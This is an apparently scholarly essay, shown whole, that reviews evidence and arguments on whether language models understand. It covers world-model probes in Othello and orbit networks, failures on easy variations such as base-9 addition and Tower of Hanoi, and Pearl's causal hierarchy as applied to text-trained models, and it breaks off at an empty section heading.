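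Similar tests on Othello suggest that such networks may instead learn which moves are legal, and only as much of the board as this requires. When the researchers trained one to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one. Even so, learning to predict moves helped with other tasks. A transformer trained to predict moves then learned to tell which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one that started from random weights.

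*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orbit experiment failed because of how it presented the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each its own token, so the network began training with no information about which intervals were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had recovered the order of the intervals only roughly, and a network can't work out a force that depends on distance if it represents positions poorly.

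They replaced the tokens with ordinary coordinates and added random noise to the past positions during training, so that small errors wouldn't build up. When the network could use 100 past positions, it learned Kepler's description of the orbit as an ellipse. Linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² ≈ 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit) but the force less well (about 0.9). When it could use only two, the probes recovered the force better than the ellipse, and the fit for the force rose to 0.999. Two positions a moment apart show where a planet is and how fast it is moving, which is enough to predict its next position using Newton's theory.

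This is good evidence that an ordinary transformer can carry information about force, but weaker evidence that it has discovered Newton's law. The researchers used probes but didn't edit activations, so they didn't test whether the network used that information. They also kept the strength of the sun's gravity the same in every example, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass. The Keplerian network also predicted orbits more accurately. Fitting an ellipse works well for continuing an orbit, so the task doesn't reward a network for finding a deeper method.

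### From small models to large ones

Othello-GPT, a small network trained only on Othello, refutes the general claim that predicting the next token can never produce anything beyond surface statistics. Its success doesn't show that an assistant tracks the world in the same way, because Othello is a closed game in which the moves determine the whole position. Failures in small networks are even harder to generalise. Liu and colleagues got a different result from the same kind of network by changing its input and training, and a large language model's training data also includes physics textbooks that state Newton's law.

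A model that can state the law may not apply it unprompted. Vafa and colleagues gave three reasoning models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of them. They didn't tell the models that these ten numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other times were poor. The test was small, with five solar systems for each model, and stronger models have since replaced all three.

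Researchers have also looked inside large models, which seem to store many more features than they have neurons, so each neuron takes part in many features. To separate the features, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to express the model's activity as a combination of a few features from a very long list. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used this method to find millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Beckmann and Queloz, one feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was present. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote that it was the bridge.

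That edit shows that the feature affects what the model writes, but it is less clear that it shows a genuine error. Stimulating someone's visual cortex can similarly make them see a flash without showing what their neurons normally represent. Beckmann and Queloz also report a dispute over whether some of the features that sparse autoencoders find are artefacts of the method rather than features of the model.

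By 2025, researchers were also tracing how features in large models work together. In one study, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, keeps a count of the characters in the current line and compares it with the line's width to decide when to start a new one. This is a small internal model that guides behaviour, although it represents the text rather than what the text is about. These studies support claims about particular features, but don't show that such models have one coherent picture of the world.

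### Three levels of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to distinguish three levels of understanding, each of which consists in grasping connections. Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of the same thing, as the bridge feature does. State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts to form facts, which can be fixed, such as the bridge being in San Francisco, or changing, such as the colours on an Othello board. Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule that explains them all.

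Their main example of the third level is a network with a single layer that learned modular addition. It worked with the numbers 0 to 112 and started again from 0 after 112, so 55 + 71 = 13. Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that it turned each number into an angle and added numbers by combining rotations. Its score for each possible answer c to the sum of a and b was in effect a total of terms of the form

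cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

for five different values of k. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. With k = 1, the answer 12 scores 0.998, almost as much as 13. A larger k separates neighbours better (with k = 40, for example, 12 would score −0.61) but gives high scores to some wrong answers further away. Only the right answer scores highly for every k.

The clearest evidence for the three levels comes from three very different systems: a large assistant, a network trained only on Othello and a network trained only on one kind of arithmetic. Beckmann and Queloz also cite circuits in large models, including one for ordinary addition, but these tend to be less tidy. They describe a large model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms running in parallel. When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway responds to "plays" and "sport" and favours sports in general,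 while another responds to the name and favours basketball.

The mechanisms sometimes conflict. In experiments on logic published in 2025, researchers found a circuit that correctly processed the form of an argument, but mechanisms that responded to the argument's content could overwhelm that circuit. A model was therefore less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being "institutions" than one about apples being fruit. Also in 2025, Merullo and colleagues removed the parts of a model that mattered for only a few inputs. The model lost much of its ability to recite text and answer questions from memory, but largely kept its ability to reason logically.

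Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that people also use shortcuts, but they think people can override them and look for a few principles that explain many things. They conclude that a model may really understand something and still not deserve the trust we would give a person who understood it, because good answers don't show which mechanisms produced them.

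## The argument that failures on easy variations show there was no understanding

A wrong answer can reveal more than a right one about how someone arrived at it. If a pupil gets a page of sums right and then fails when the teacher puts them in a different order, the teacher will suspect that the pupil memorised a list of answers. Critics of language models argue in a similar way:

1. The model solves a certain kind of problem.
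2. It fails an easy variation that anyone who understood the problem could solve.
3. Therefore the model never understood the problem.

The argument depends on several assumptions that critics often leave unstated. The variation must be about as easy as the original, and the model must have grasped what changed. The failure must come from the model, not from how the experimenters ran or marked the test. People who understand the problem must also seldom fail the variation, since otherwise the second premise is false. Even when all this holds, "never understood" may be too strong, because a model could have a sound method that works only over a limited range or that a cruder mechanism sometimes overrides.

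### Addition in base 9

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) took 11 familiar tasks and changed a rule in each while keeping the general procedure the same. In the best-known case, models had to add two-digit numbers in base 9, which uses the digits 0 to 8 and carries at nine instead of ten. The sum 27 + 35 is 62 in base 10 but 63 in base 9, because 7 + 5 makes one nine with three left over, so you write 3 and carry 1. Other tasks involved a fictional version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, chess with the knights and bishops swapped, and chords on a retuned guitar.

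Since a model might overlook the new rule, each task came with a comprehension check. For base 9, the model had to name the number after a given one. The number after 28 is 30, and a model that answers 29 is still counting in base 10.

The four models tested, GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2, are long outdated. They mostly beat chance on the altered tasks but did much worse than on the familiar ones, and in arithmetic some scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. GPT-4 usually passed the comprehension checks, so misreading the rule doesn't explain its failures. All the models added better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rarer, as you would expect if they relied partly on recall. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

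Wu and colleagues conclude that models combine reasoning with recitation, which is a weaker claim than the critics'. They also concede that some of the altered tasks may be harder. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and a musician asked for a note of a tune in an unusual key may first recall it in the usual key and then transpose it. Wu and colleagues didn't test people, but they suppose that people could cope with the new rules given enough time. That is plausible, though they admit that their models may not have had the equivalent of enough time.

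Later models passed easy versions of the test. In *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025), GPT-4o and o1-mini, both released in 2024, solved every problem in a small experiment on number bases, even when the experimenters randomised the symbols. Harder arithmetic still causes trouble, at least for weaker models. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues gave eight open-weight reasoning models 32 attempts at each problem, with numbers of up to ten digits. The models solved every base-10 addition problem at least once. In base-7 multiplication, the hardest of the four combinations of base and operation, they left an average of 40% of the problems unsolved.

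The repeated attempts help separate competence from performance. On three-digit addition in base 7, the smallest model was right 8% of the time on the first attempt but solved 98% of the problems within 32 attempts. There are nearly 600 possible sums, so 32 random guesses would include the right one only about 5% of the time. The model evidently had some method of adding in base 7 but carried it out unreliably. It never succeeded at multiplying numbers of seven or more digits in base 7, and the critics' conclusion is more plausible there. All eight models date from 2025 and are well behind the leading models of late 2026.

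Two other experiments show that a failure at arithmetic can be misleading. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) reports that models' accuracy fell by an average of about 66–87% when numerals were written in a script other than the familiar 0 to 9. A key matching the unfamiliar digits to the familiar ones helped most, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in reading the numbers, not in calculating with them. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports that leading models of 2025 made mistakes in ordinary base-10 addition when they had to give only the answer, and that most had a noticeable error rate by 20 digits. Errors in carrying and in lining up the digits accounted for 62.9% of GPT-5's mistakes and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. People make the same mistakes when they add 20-digit numbers in their heads, and we don't conclude that they don't understand addition.

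### People fail some variations too

In a psychology puzzle called the Wason selection task, people see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule "If a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The answer is A and 7, but most people don't choose the 7. They do much better when each card has a customer's drink on one side and age on the other, and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, even though the logic is the same.

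*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) compared people with models on this task, on judging whether syllogisms are valid, and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Both people and models answered more accurately when the content of a problem supported the correct inference. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that models did better on their logic problems when more of the premises were true in the real world.

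So if failing the version with letters and numbers shows that a model doesn't understand "if", most people don't understand it either. Few critics would accept this, and the alternative is to admit that understanding can depend on content. But this reply applies only to variations that people also fail. And people may see their mistake once someone explains it, so a model that kept making the mistake after the same explanation would show less understanding than they do.

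### Defining a concept and failing to use it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, looked for failures that people wouldn't share. They first argue that exams work for humans, despite covering a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a concept, because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will expose the mistake.

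In their notation, an interpretation f of a concept gives 1 to each string that it counts as valid and 0 to the rest, and f* is the correct interpretation. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if no human misunderstanding fits the right answers to all of them:

if f is a human interpretation and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers every question in S correctly but its interpretation differs from f* elsewhere. The name comes from the Potemkin villages, façades that supposedly made empty land look settled. If models can misunderstand in ways that people can't, there is further reason for caution about results like GPT-4's on the bar exam.

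The researchers used definitions as the keystone, asking seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. They then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly. They misclassified just over a quarter of the examples, where random guessing would have misclassified half, and failed 40% of the time when asked to produce or edit an example. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme.

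This is better evidence than the base-9 results in one respect, because applying a concept seems to require nothing beyond the concept itself. But the comparison with people rests on examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept wouldn't make, and Mancoridis and colleagues didn't measure how often people who can define the concepts misapply them. Economics students can surely recite the definition of Pareto optimality and still misjudge a case. Some questions also called for judgement. The examples of psychological bias came from 40 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and experts decided which posts were biased.

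Because one definition might be too easy a test, the researchers also required correct classifications before crediting a model with the concept. Models that met both requirements were only modestly more likely to answer all ten further questions correctly. But this is a demanding standard, since a model that was right 90% of the time would get all ten right only 35% of the time.

In a further experiment, models had to produce an example or a non-example of a concept and later say which it was. Their inconsistency was scored from 0 (perfectly consistent) to 1 (no better than chance). GPT-4o scored 0.64, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.03 and 0.04. But R1 still couldn't reliably apply the concepts it had defined. It failed 52% of the editing tasks, and no other model failed more.

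The researchers also had models write new questions, answer them and mark the answers. In one case, Claude correctly said that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then disagreed with its own answer. Such a contradiction shows that something went wrong, but counting every one as a misunderstanding of the concept ignores the possibility that some are slips.

All the models in these experiments date from 2024 or early 2025, so the failure rates are out of date. The question about exams remains open for every new model until someone tests whether it applies concepts as it defines them.

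### Towers, boats and checkers

The most widely publicised study of this kind, Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made longer without changing their rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, but the same simple procedure works for any number of disks. In River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present.

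The models included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They did well on small puzzles, did worse as the puzzles grew, and beyond a certain size failed almost every time. In the Tower of Hanoi, this began at seven or eight disks. Near this point the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. They failed at about the same size even when the prompt contained the solution procedure and they only had to follow it.

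Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, that the test was at fault. Apple had required a full list of moves, and one model had stopped partway through a list, writing that it was doing so "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen instead asked for a program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote correct ones, though he ran only a few trials. He also pointed out that Apple had marked models wrong for not solving River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which have no solution.

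The objection about River Crossing was right, and Apple's revised version leaves out those cases, along with towers of more than 12 disks. But the output limit doesn't explain the main result. Lawsen himself calculated that a limit of 64,000 tokens allows 12 or 13 disks, and most models failed before nine. Shojaee and colleagues add that the first wrong move usually came early, around move 40 of 255 for eight disks, and that the models also mostly failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which needs only 11 crossings. The program that solves the tower puzzle is a standard textbook exercise that models have probably seen many times.

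*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated both puzzles with a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even when asked for only a few moves at a time, which removes the problem of length, the model began to fail at around eight disks. On solvable versions of River Crossing it did far better than the models in Apple's study, and it succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. Those versions are easier than their size suggests, because with four seats one pair can ferry all the others across in turn. The model struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work.

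### Does a collapse show a lack of reasoning?

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume that as puzzles get harder, a model's accuracy will decline gradually if it really reasons and collapse if it relies on shortcuts. They tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles and report that accuracy often fell by more than 50% beyond some level of difficulty.

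But their own formula undermines the assumption. If a model makes each move correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, the probability of L correct moves in a row is

P = pᴸ

In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk roughly doubles L, so even a small, constant error rate produces a collapse:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no error at 99% per move | Chance of no error at 99.9% per move |
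|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost zero | 2% |

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation. Models had to give the first moves for a ten-disk tower whose disks had shuffled labels, so they couldn't recite a memorised solution. Accuracy fell with the number of moves as it would if small random errors accumulated. But Apple's results don't fit a single error rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which implies an error rate well below 1%, whereas a first mistake around the 40th move suggests about 2%. Perhaps the models had memorised the solutions for small towers, or had more trouble keeping track of tall ones.

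In Checker Jumping, another of Apple's puzzles, the errors don't look random. Two equal rows of checkers have to change places by sliding and jumping. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models the strategy and asked for one move at a time. Most moves were almost always right, but at a few positions the models were wrong more than half the time, and taking a majority vote among several answers only confirmed the mistake. This looks like a real but local gap in the model's grasp of the puzzle, and different models had trouble at different positions. When GPT-5.2 also had to look several moves ahead at the doubtful positions, it solved the puzzle in at least 80% of runs with 13 to 17 checkers a side. Seventeen a side takes 323 moves, while the models Apple tested had collapsed at around four a side, which takes 24.

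Models have also become better at carrying out long procedures without such help. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 could carry out just over 100 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that, with help, a model solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves, without a mistake. The method split the task into single moves and chose each one by a vote among separate calls to the model. The software around the model was therefore responsible for much of the accuracy, so the result is evidence about the whole system rather than the model alone.

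GPT-5 still failed on larger puzzles. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) lists its results on logic puzzles at four levels of difficulty. For ten of the puzzles, it solved all 50 trivial instances, 38 easy ones, 33 normal ones and four hard ones. On one of those puzzles, Solo, GPT-5 failed all five easy instances after unusually short reasoning, but solved nine of the ten normal and hard ones. That result is a reason to be wary of inferring a level of understanding from such figures.

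### When it is fair to set a harder test

Critics tend to propose a harder test each time models pass one, and this is often reasonable, though defenders accuse them of moving the goalposts. A pass is weak evidence of understanding if the questions had leaked into the training data or if a shortcut could have produced the right answers. Shuffling the labels on the ten-disk tower was a fair change because it removed one way to succeed by recall and left the puzzle otherwise the same.

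A harder test can also be unfair because it tests a different claim. Anyone who understands addition can learn to add two-digit numbers in base 9, so a model's failure to do so is a reason to doubt that it understands addition. But most people who understand multiplication would make a mistake somewhere when multiplying ten-digit numbers in base 7. A critic who moves from the first test to the second is now testing whether the model can do a long calculation without a mistake, which may matter more than understanding to someone deciding whether to rely on the model.

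Apple's refusal to let models write programs raises the same problem. Shojaee and colleagues compare it to a teacher making students do integrals by hand when software could do them. This is reasonable for testing unaided reasoning. But a student who can explain a method and write a program that carries it out, but slips on the 40th line of a calculation, has still shown some understanding of the method, even if the calculation gets a low mark.

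The claim that a model lacks understanding becomes unfalsifiable if critics count every failure as evidence for it and no success as evidence against it. Testing variations until the model fails one has nearly the same effect. A model that passes any given variation 95% of the time will fail at least one of 20 independent variations 64% of the time, so a single striking failure is weak evidence against understanding unless the critic also reports how many variations the model passed.

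Defenders can make their position equally safe from refutation by blaming every failure on the prompt, since, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, no one can rule out that a better prompt would have worked. Both sides can avoid this by saying beforehand which variation they will use, how well people do on it, and what result would change their minds. A critic who had done this in 2023 with two-digit addition in base 9 would by now have had to give up that example, though not the general worry that models recite.

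## The argument that observation alone cannot teach causal reasoning

Failures at base-9 addition or Checker Jumping count only against the models that failed, and a better model can overturn them. Critics who deny that language models can reason about causes appeal to something more general, a theorem about how much anyone can learn by watching. It grew out of the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), Pearl said that deep learning was stuck at the level of associations and that its achievements amounted to "just fitting a curve to data". For language models, the argument runs roughly as follows:

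1. A language model learns only by observing text.
2. Observing which things go together doesn't settle what would happen if someone changed one of them, unless the observer already has some causal knowledge.
3. Text gives a language model no causal knowledge.
4. Therefore a language model can't learn what would happen if someone changed something.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The theorem is about structural causal models. A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable, and each equation computes its variable from that variable's causes and from chance:

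Vᵢ = fᵢ(causes of Vᵢ, Uᵢ)

Here Uᵢ stands for background factors that the model assigns probabilities to but doesn't explain. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an imaginary drug. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Most resistant patients have high blood pressure, and nobody else does. Doctors usually give the drug to patients with high blood pressure and withhold it from the rest. Among patients who take the drug, all the resistant ones survive and all the others die. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

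The equations answer questions at three levels:

| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association (seeing) | How many of the patients who took the drug survived? | 74%, compared with 32% of those who didn't take it |
| Intervention (doing) | How many would survive if everyone took the drug? | 25%, compared with 40% if nobody took it |
| Counterfactual (imagining) | Of the patients who died without the drug, how many would have survived with it? | About 2% |

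The patients who took the drug did well because doctors gave it mostly to the resistant ones. An intervention, written do(X = 1), replaces the doctors' equation with the constant 1 and leaves the other equations unchanged. Everyone then gets the drug, whatever their blood pressure, and only the resistant quarter survive.

A counterfactual question is about particular patients, so the answer depends on what actually happened to them. Nearly all the patients who died without the drug lacked resistance and would have died even if they had taken the drug. No trial can go back and treat a patient who has died. According to Pearl's note *3 layer causal hierarchy*, researchers can answer questions about interventions with randomised trials, but they need the structural equations, or at least some of their properties, to answer counterfactual questions.

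### Worlds that look the same

Someone who knows all the equations can answer questions at every level. But a learner usually has only data, and different equations can produce the same data.

Suppose that in one world X is a fair coin and Y = X, while in another Y is a fair coin and X = Y. In both worlds the two variables are both 0 half the time and both 1 half the time, so nobody could tell the worlds apart by watching, however long they watched. Now someone reaches in and sets X to 1. Where Y copies X, Y becomes 1 as well:

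P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 1

Where X copies Y, setting X by hand has no effect on Y, which is still a fair coin:

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = ½

A barometer is like the second world, where X is the reading and Y is the air pressure. One experiment on X is often enough to tell which world one is in, and a few more will leave little doubt.

Experiments can also fail to settle a causal question. Let X and U be independent fair coins, and suppose an observer sees X and Y but never U. In one world, Y = X xor U, which means that Y is 1 when exactly one of X and U is 1. In the other, Y = U.

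| X | U | Y, if Y = X xor U | Y, if Y = U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The four rows are equally likely, so each combination of X and Y occurs a quarter of the time in both worlds. Experiments also give the same result in both worlds, because Y is 1 in half the cases whether one sets X to 0 or to 1.

But suppose that on one occasion X and Y were both 0. Would Y have been 1 if X had been 1? In both worlds, U must have been 0 on that occasion. If we keep U at 0 and change X to 1, Y becomes 1 in the xor world but stays 0 in the other, so the answer is yes only in the xor world.

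If X is a treatment, Y is recovery and U is a hidden trait, then in the xor world the treatment cures every patient with U = 0 and prevents recovery in every patient with U = 1. In the other world it has no effect. In both worlds, a randomised trial would find that half the patients recover whether or not they are treated. Bareinboim and colleagues use nearly the same equations for a patient who took a treatment and died. In one of their worlds the patient would have died without the treatment too, and in the other the treatment caused the death.

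### What the theorem proves

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such cases are typical. In their terms, a level "collapses" to a lower one if every structural causal model that matches the true model at the lower level also matches it at the higher level. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that the levels almost never collapse.

The word "almost" is needed only for the step from interventions to counterfactuals. The step from observation to intervention has no exceptions. Whatever the true equations are, some other set would produce the same observations but different effects of intervening. The world in which X is a fair coin and Y = X is an exception at the higher step, because if Y matches X every time an experimenter sets X, then Y would have been different on any given occasion if X had been. "Almost never" means that a structural causal model picked at random from any smooth probability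 distribution has no chance of being an exception, just as a dart has no chance of landing exactly on a line of zero width. But engineers don't build machines at random, and they often want an output to depend on an input with no contribution from chance.

Whether there is a collapse can also depend on how one describes the system. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that one can find out what a language model might have answered to a different prompt simply by giving it that prompt, because its actual answer to the original prompt is irrelevant. Other researchers use a method that depends on how the model's software makes its random choices, and so requires access to that software. The dispute is over how to represent chance, which U represents in the xor example.

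The theorem's other qualification is more important for language models. The theorem applies only to a learner with no causal assumptions, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general impossibility result. A little causal knowledge can be enough to answer a causal question from observations. Suppose a researcher has only the hospital's records, but knows that blood pressure is the only thing linked to resistance that affects who gets the drug. The researcher can compare treated and untreated patients who have the same blood pressure, then weight the results by how common high blood pressure is. This gives the correct survival rates without an experiment: 25% if everyone takes the drug and 40% if nobody does.

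Some authors leave out the qualification. *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026), for example, cites the theorem as establishing that "associational data cannot answer interventional questions". But the hospital records are associational data, and an interventional question can be answered exactly from them with one causal assumption.

### Causal parrots

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Parrots* that a language model's training data may contain the causal assumptions the theorem requires. They call this a "loop hole" in the theorem, which otherwise seems to show that no model, however large, could learn to do causal inference. For example, a language model can read in Wikipedia that altitude affects temperature, which a researcher could work out by measuring both in many towns.

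They make this precise by calling one structural causal model "meta" relative to another if observing the first is enough to answer questions about interventions in the second. For example, countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, with a correlation of 0.791, probably because rich countries have more of both. An ordinary causal model of this has variables for chocolate, laureates and wealth. The meta model has one variable, whose value is a diagram with arrows from wealth to chocolate and from wealth to laureates. Anyone who sees the diagram can tell that giving people more chocolate wouldn't win their country more prizes.

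Zečević and colleagues then make a much stronger conjecture, that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when the answer was in its training data and giving it minimises the training error. If so, models are "causal parrots" that recite what people have written about causes. Proving this would require identifying the process that put the causal facts into the training text, and showing that reciting them minimises the training error. They call both "arguably infeasible or at least fiendishly difficult to validate", and test only whether models give the recorded answers. Most of the models they tested were from the time of GPT-3 and are long outdated.

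One of their own results fits poorly with the conjecture. They asked GPT-4 six questions about chains of causes with invented names such as "Quab" and "Blaong", and it answered all six correctly. The training text presumably contained nothing about what a Quab causes. It surely did contain the general principle that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C, and one could count that as the recorded fact. But applying a general principle to unfamiliar terms is normally called reasoning rather than parroting.

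They also suggest that learning from physical measurements is what we mean by understanding, and that reading an article doesn't involve this. That standard would be hard for people to meet, since hardly anyone who knows that smoking causes cancer has measured the effect.

### Pearl changes his mind

In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Mackenzie (2023) asked Pearl, his co-author on a book about causation, whether AI programs were still confined to the level of observation. Pearl replied that the old restrictions "do not hold anymore because the data is text", and text may contain information about interventions and counterfactuals. He said he had to reconsider his own proof because it hadn't occurred to him that the training data could contain causal information.

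This reply doesn't dispute the theorem but rejects the premise that text gives a model no causal knowledge. By the theorem, observing smoking and cancer doesn't settle whether smoking causes cancer, but this doesn't rule out settling the question by observing sentences about smoking and cancer. A model only observes the published report of a randomised trial, but the report describes an intervention. The variables that a language model observes directly are words, so the knowledge the theorem rules out is how a text would have continued if someone had forced a different word into it.

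More recent versions of the argument tend to overlook this difference. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) attributes models' trouble with counterfactual questions to training only on observational, factual data. But people also write about what didn't happen, as when judges ask whether an injury would have occurred but for the defendant's carelessness, or historians argue over whether a war could have been avoided. Bai (2025), in *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN*, identifies next-token prediction with Granger causality, a statistical notion in which one thing "causes" another if its past helps to predict the other's future. By this definition, a falling barometer causes storms, because it helps to predict them. Bai concludes that next-token prediction can't amount to genuine causal reasoning. Granger causality may fairly describe how earlier words help a model predict later ones, but it doesn't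 follow that a model can't learn from a meteorology textbook that barometers have no effect on the weather.

Despite what he conceded, Pearl held that ChatGPT has no causal model of its own. He had asked it about a firing squad in which two riflemen shoot on a captain's signal and either shot would kill the prisoner. The question was whether the prisoner would have lived if one rifleman had held his fire. After several prompts, ChatGPT explained correctly that the other man's shot would still have killed him. Pearl predicted that on a problem about inoculation with the same structure, the user would have to start prompting again from scratch. This was a prediction about one system of 2023 rather than an argument from the theorem, and tests on problems with matching structures could confirm or refute it.

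What a model can learn from text is also limited. Zečević and colleagues point out that a model learns false causal claims along with true ones. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that causal knowledge isn't enough without accurate statistics. Suppose a model knew exactly what the imaginary drug does to each kind of patient, but believed that 60% of patients were resistant instead of 25%. It would calculate that 60% would survive if everyone took the drug and 54% if nobody did, so it would recommend a drug that actually lowers survival from 40% to 25%. This is a good objection to assuming that a model with the right causal diagram will give the right advice. It is weaker when a trial has already measured the effect, since the model can report the result without calculating it.

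### An impossibility proof from 2026

Text doesn't help with variables that nobody has written about. Causal discovery is the task of working out from data which variables cause which. Some tests give a language model only statements such as "A correlates with B" and "B and D are independent given A", then ask whether a causal claim follows. Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, say they have proved that models must fail at this as the number of variables grows, whatever their size or training data.

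The proof concerns the score that a model gives to a question together with a possible answer. It assumes that this score has the form

s(z) = ⟨w, φ(z)⟩

where φ turns the question and answer into a list of features, w is a list of weights, and the score is the sum of the features multiplied by their weights. It also makes three further assumptions. Training changes the weights but leaves the features essentially fixed, a condition known as lazy training. The weights and the features have limited overall size, at most B and κ respectively. And the right and wrong answers, each taken together with the question, have nearly identical features, with a similarity of at least 1 − δ. It follows that

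s(right) − s(wrong) ≤ Bκ√(2δ)

If B is 10 and κ is 1, the scores can differ by up to 2 when the similarity is 98%, but by only up to 0.2 when it is 99.98%. Questions about more variables are longer, but the part that differs between a right and a wrong answer stays short. Roy and Parbhoo argue that δ therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/d², where d is the number of variables, so the gap between the scores shrinks towards zero.

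The inequality is correct but has nothing to do with causation. It would equally imply that such a model can't reliably distinguish a long contract from the same contract with one "not" added. The conclusion also depends on the assumption of lazy training, which poorly describes how networks learn in practice. Othello-GPT, for example, acquired most of its representation of the board in training. Roy and Parbhoo themselves state that networks must leave the lazy regime to learn new representations, and that leaving it is how to avoid their theorem's conclusion.

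The assumption that right and wrong answers look nearly identical is also doubtful for reasoning models. The proof assumes that the two chains of reasoning differ only in the last step, but correct and incorrect solutions often diverge much earlier. The proof covers training on examples, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and learning from examples in the prompt, but not the training that rewards reasoning models for solving checkable problems.

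Their main illustration is also mistaken. They say that observations could in principle distinguish a chain, V₁ → V₂ → V₃, from a fork, V₁ ← V₂ → V₃. But both imply that V₁ and V₃ are correlated and become independent given V₂, and neither implies any other independence. That evidence therefore can't distinguish them, and a language model that fails to do so has made no error. The test covers only what holds in every diagram that fits the statements, so a chain and a fork that produce the same statements have the same correct answers.

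Roy and Parbhoo propose a way around this obstacle. A language model first suggests several causal diagrams. It then answers questions such as "Does V₃ change under do(V₁ = v)?", while a separate program raises the probability of the diagrams that fit its answers. This raised one model's score on a standard test from 34.2 to 93.2 out of 100. The results on their own larger test are harder to interpret, because the right answer to every question is no, so a program that always answered no would get full marks.

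The questions are described as interventions, but nobody runs an experiment. The same model answers them, with its weights unchanged, and it is given only the same list of correlations. If those correlations leave the direction of a causal arrow open, the model's answer about the imagined experiment is a guess. The method may well help a model draw the conclusions that the correlations support, but it can't supply the information that a real experiment would.

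### Learning how to experiment

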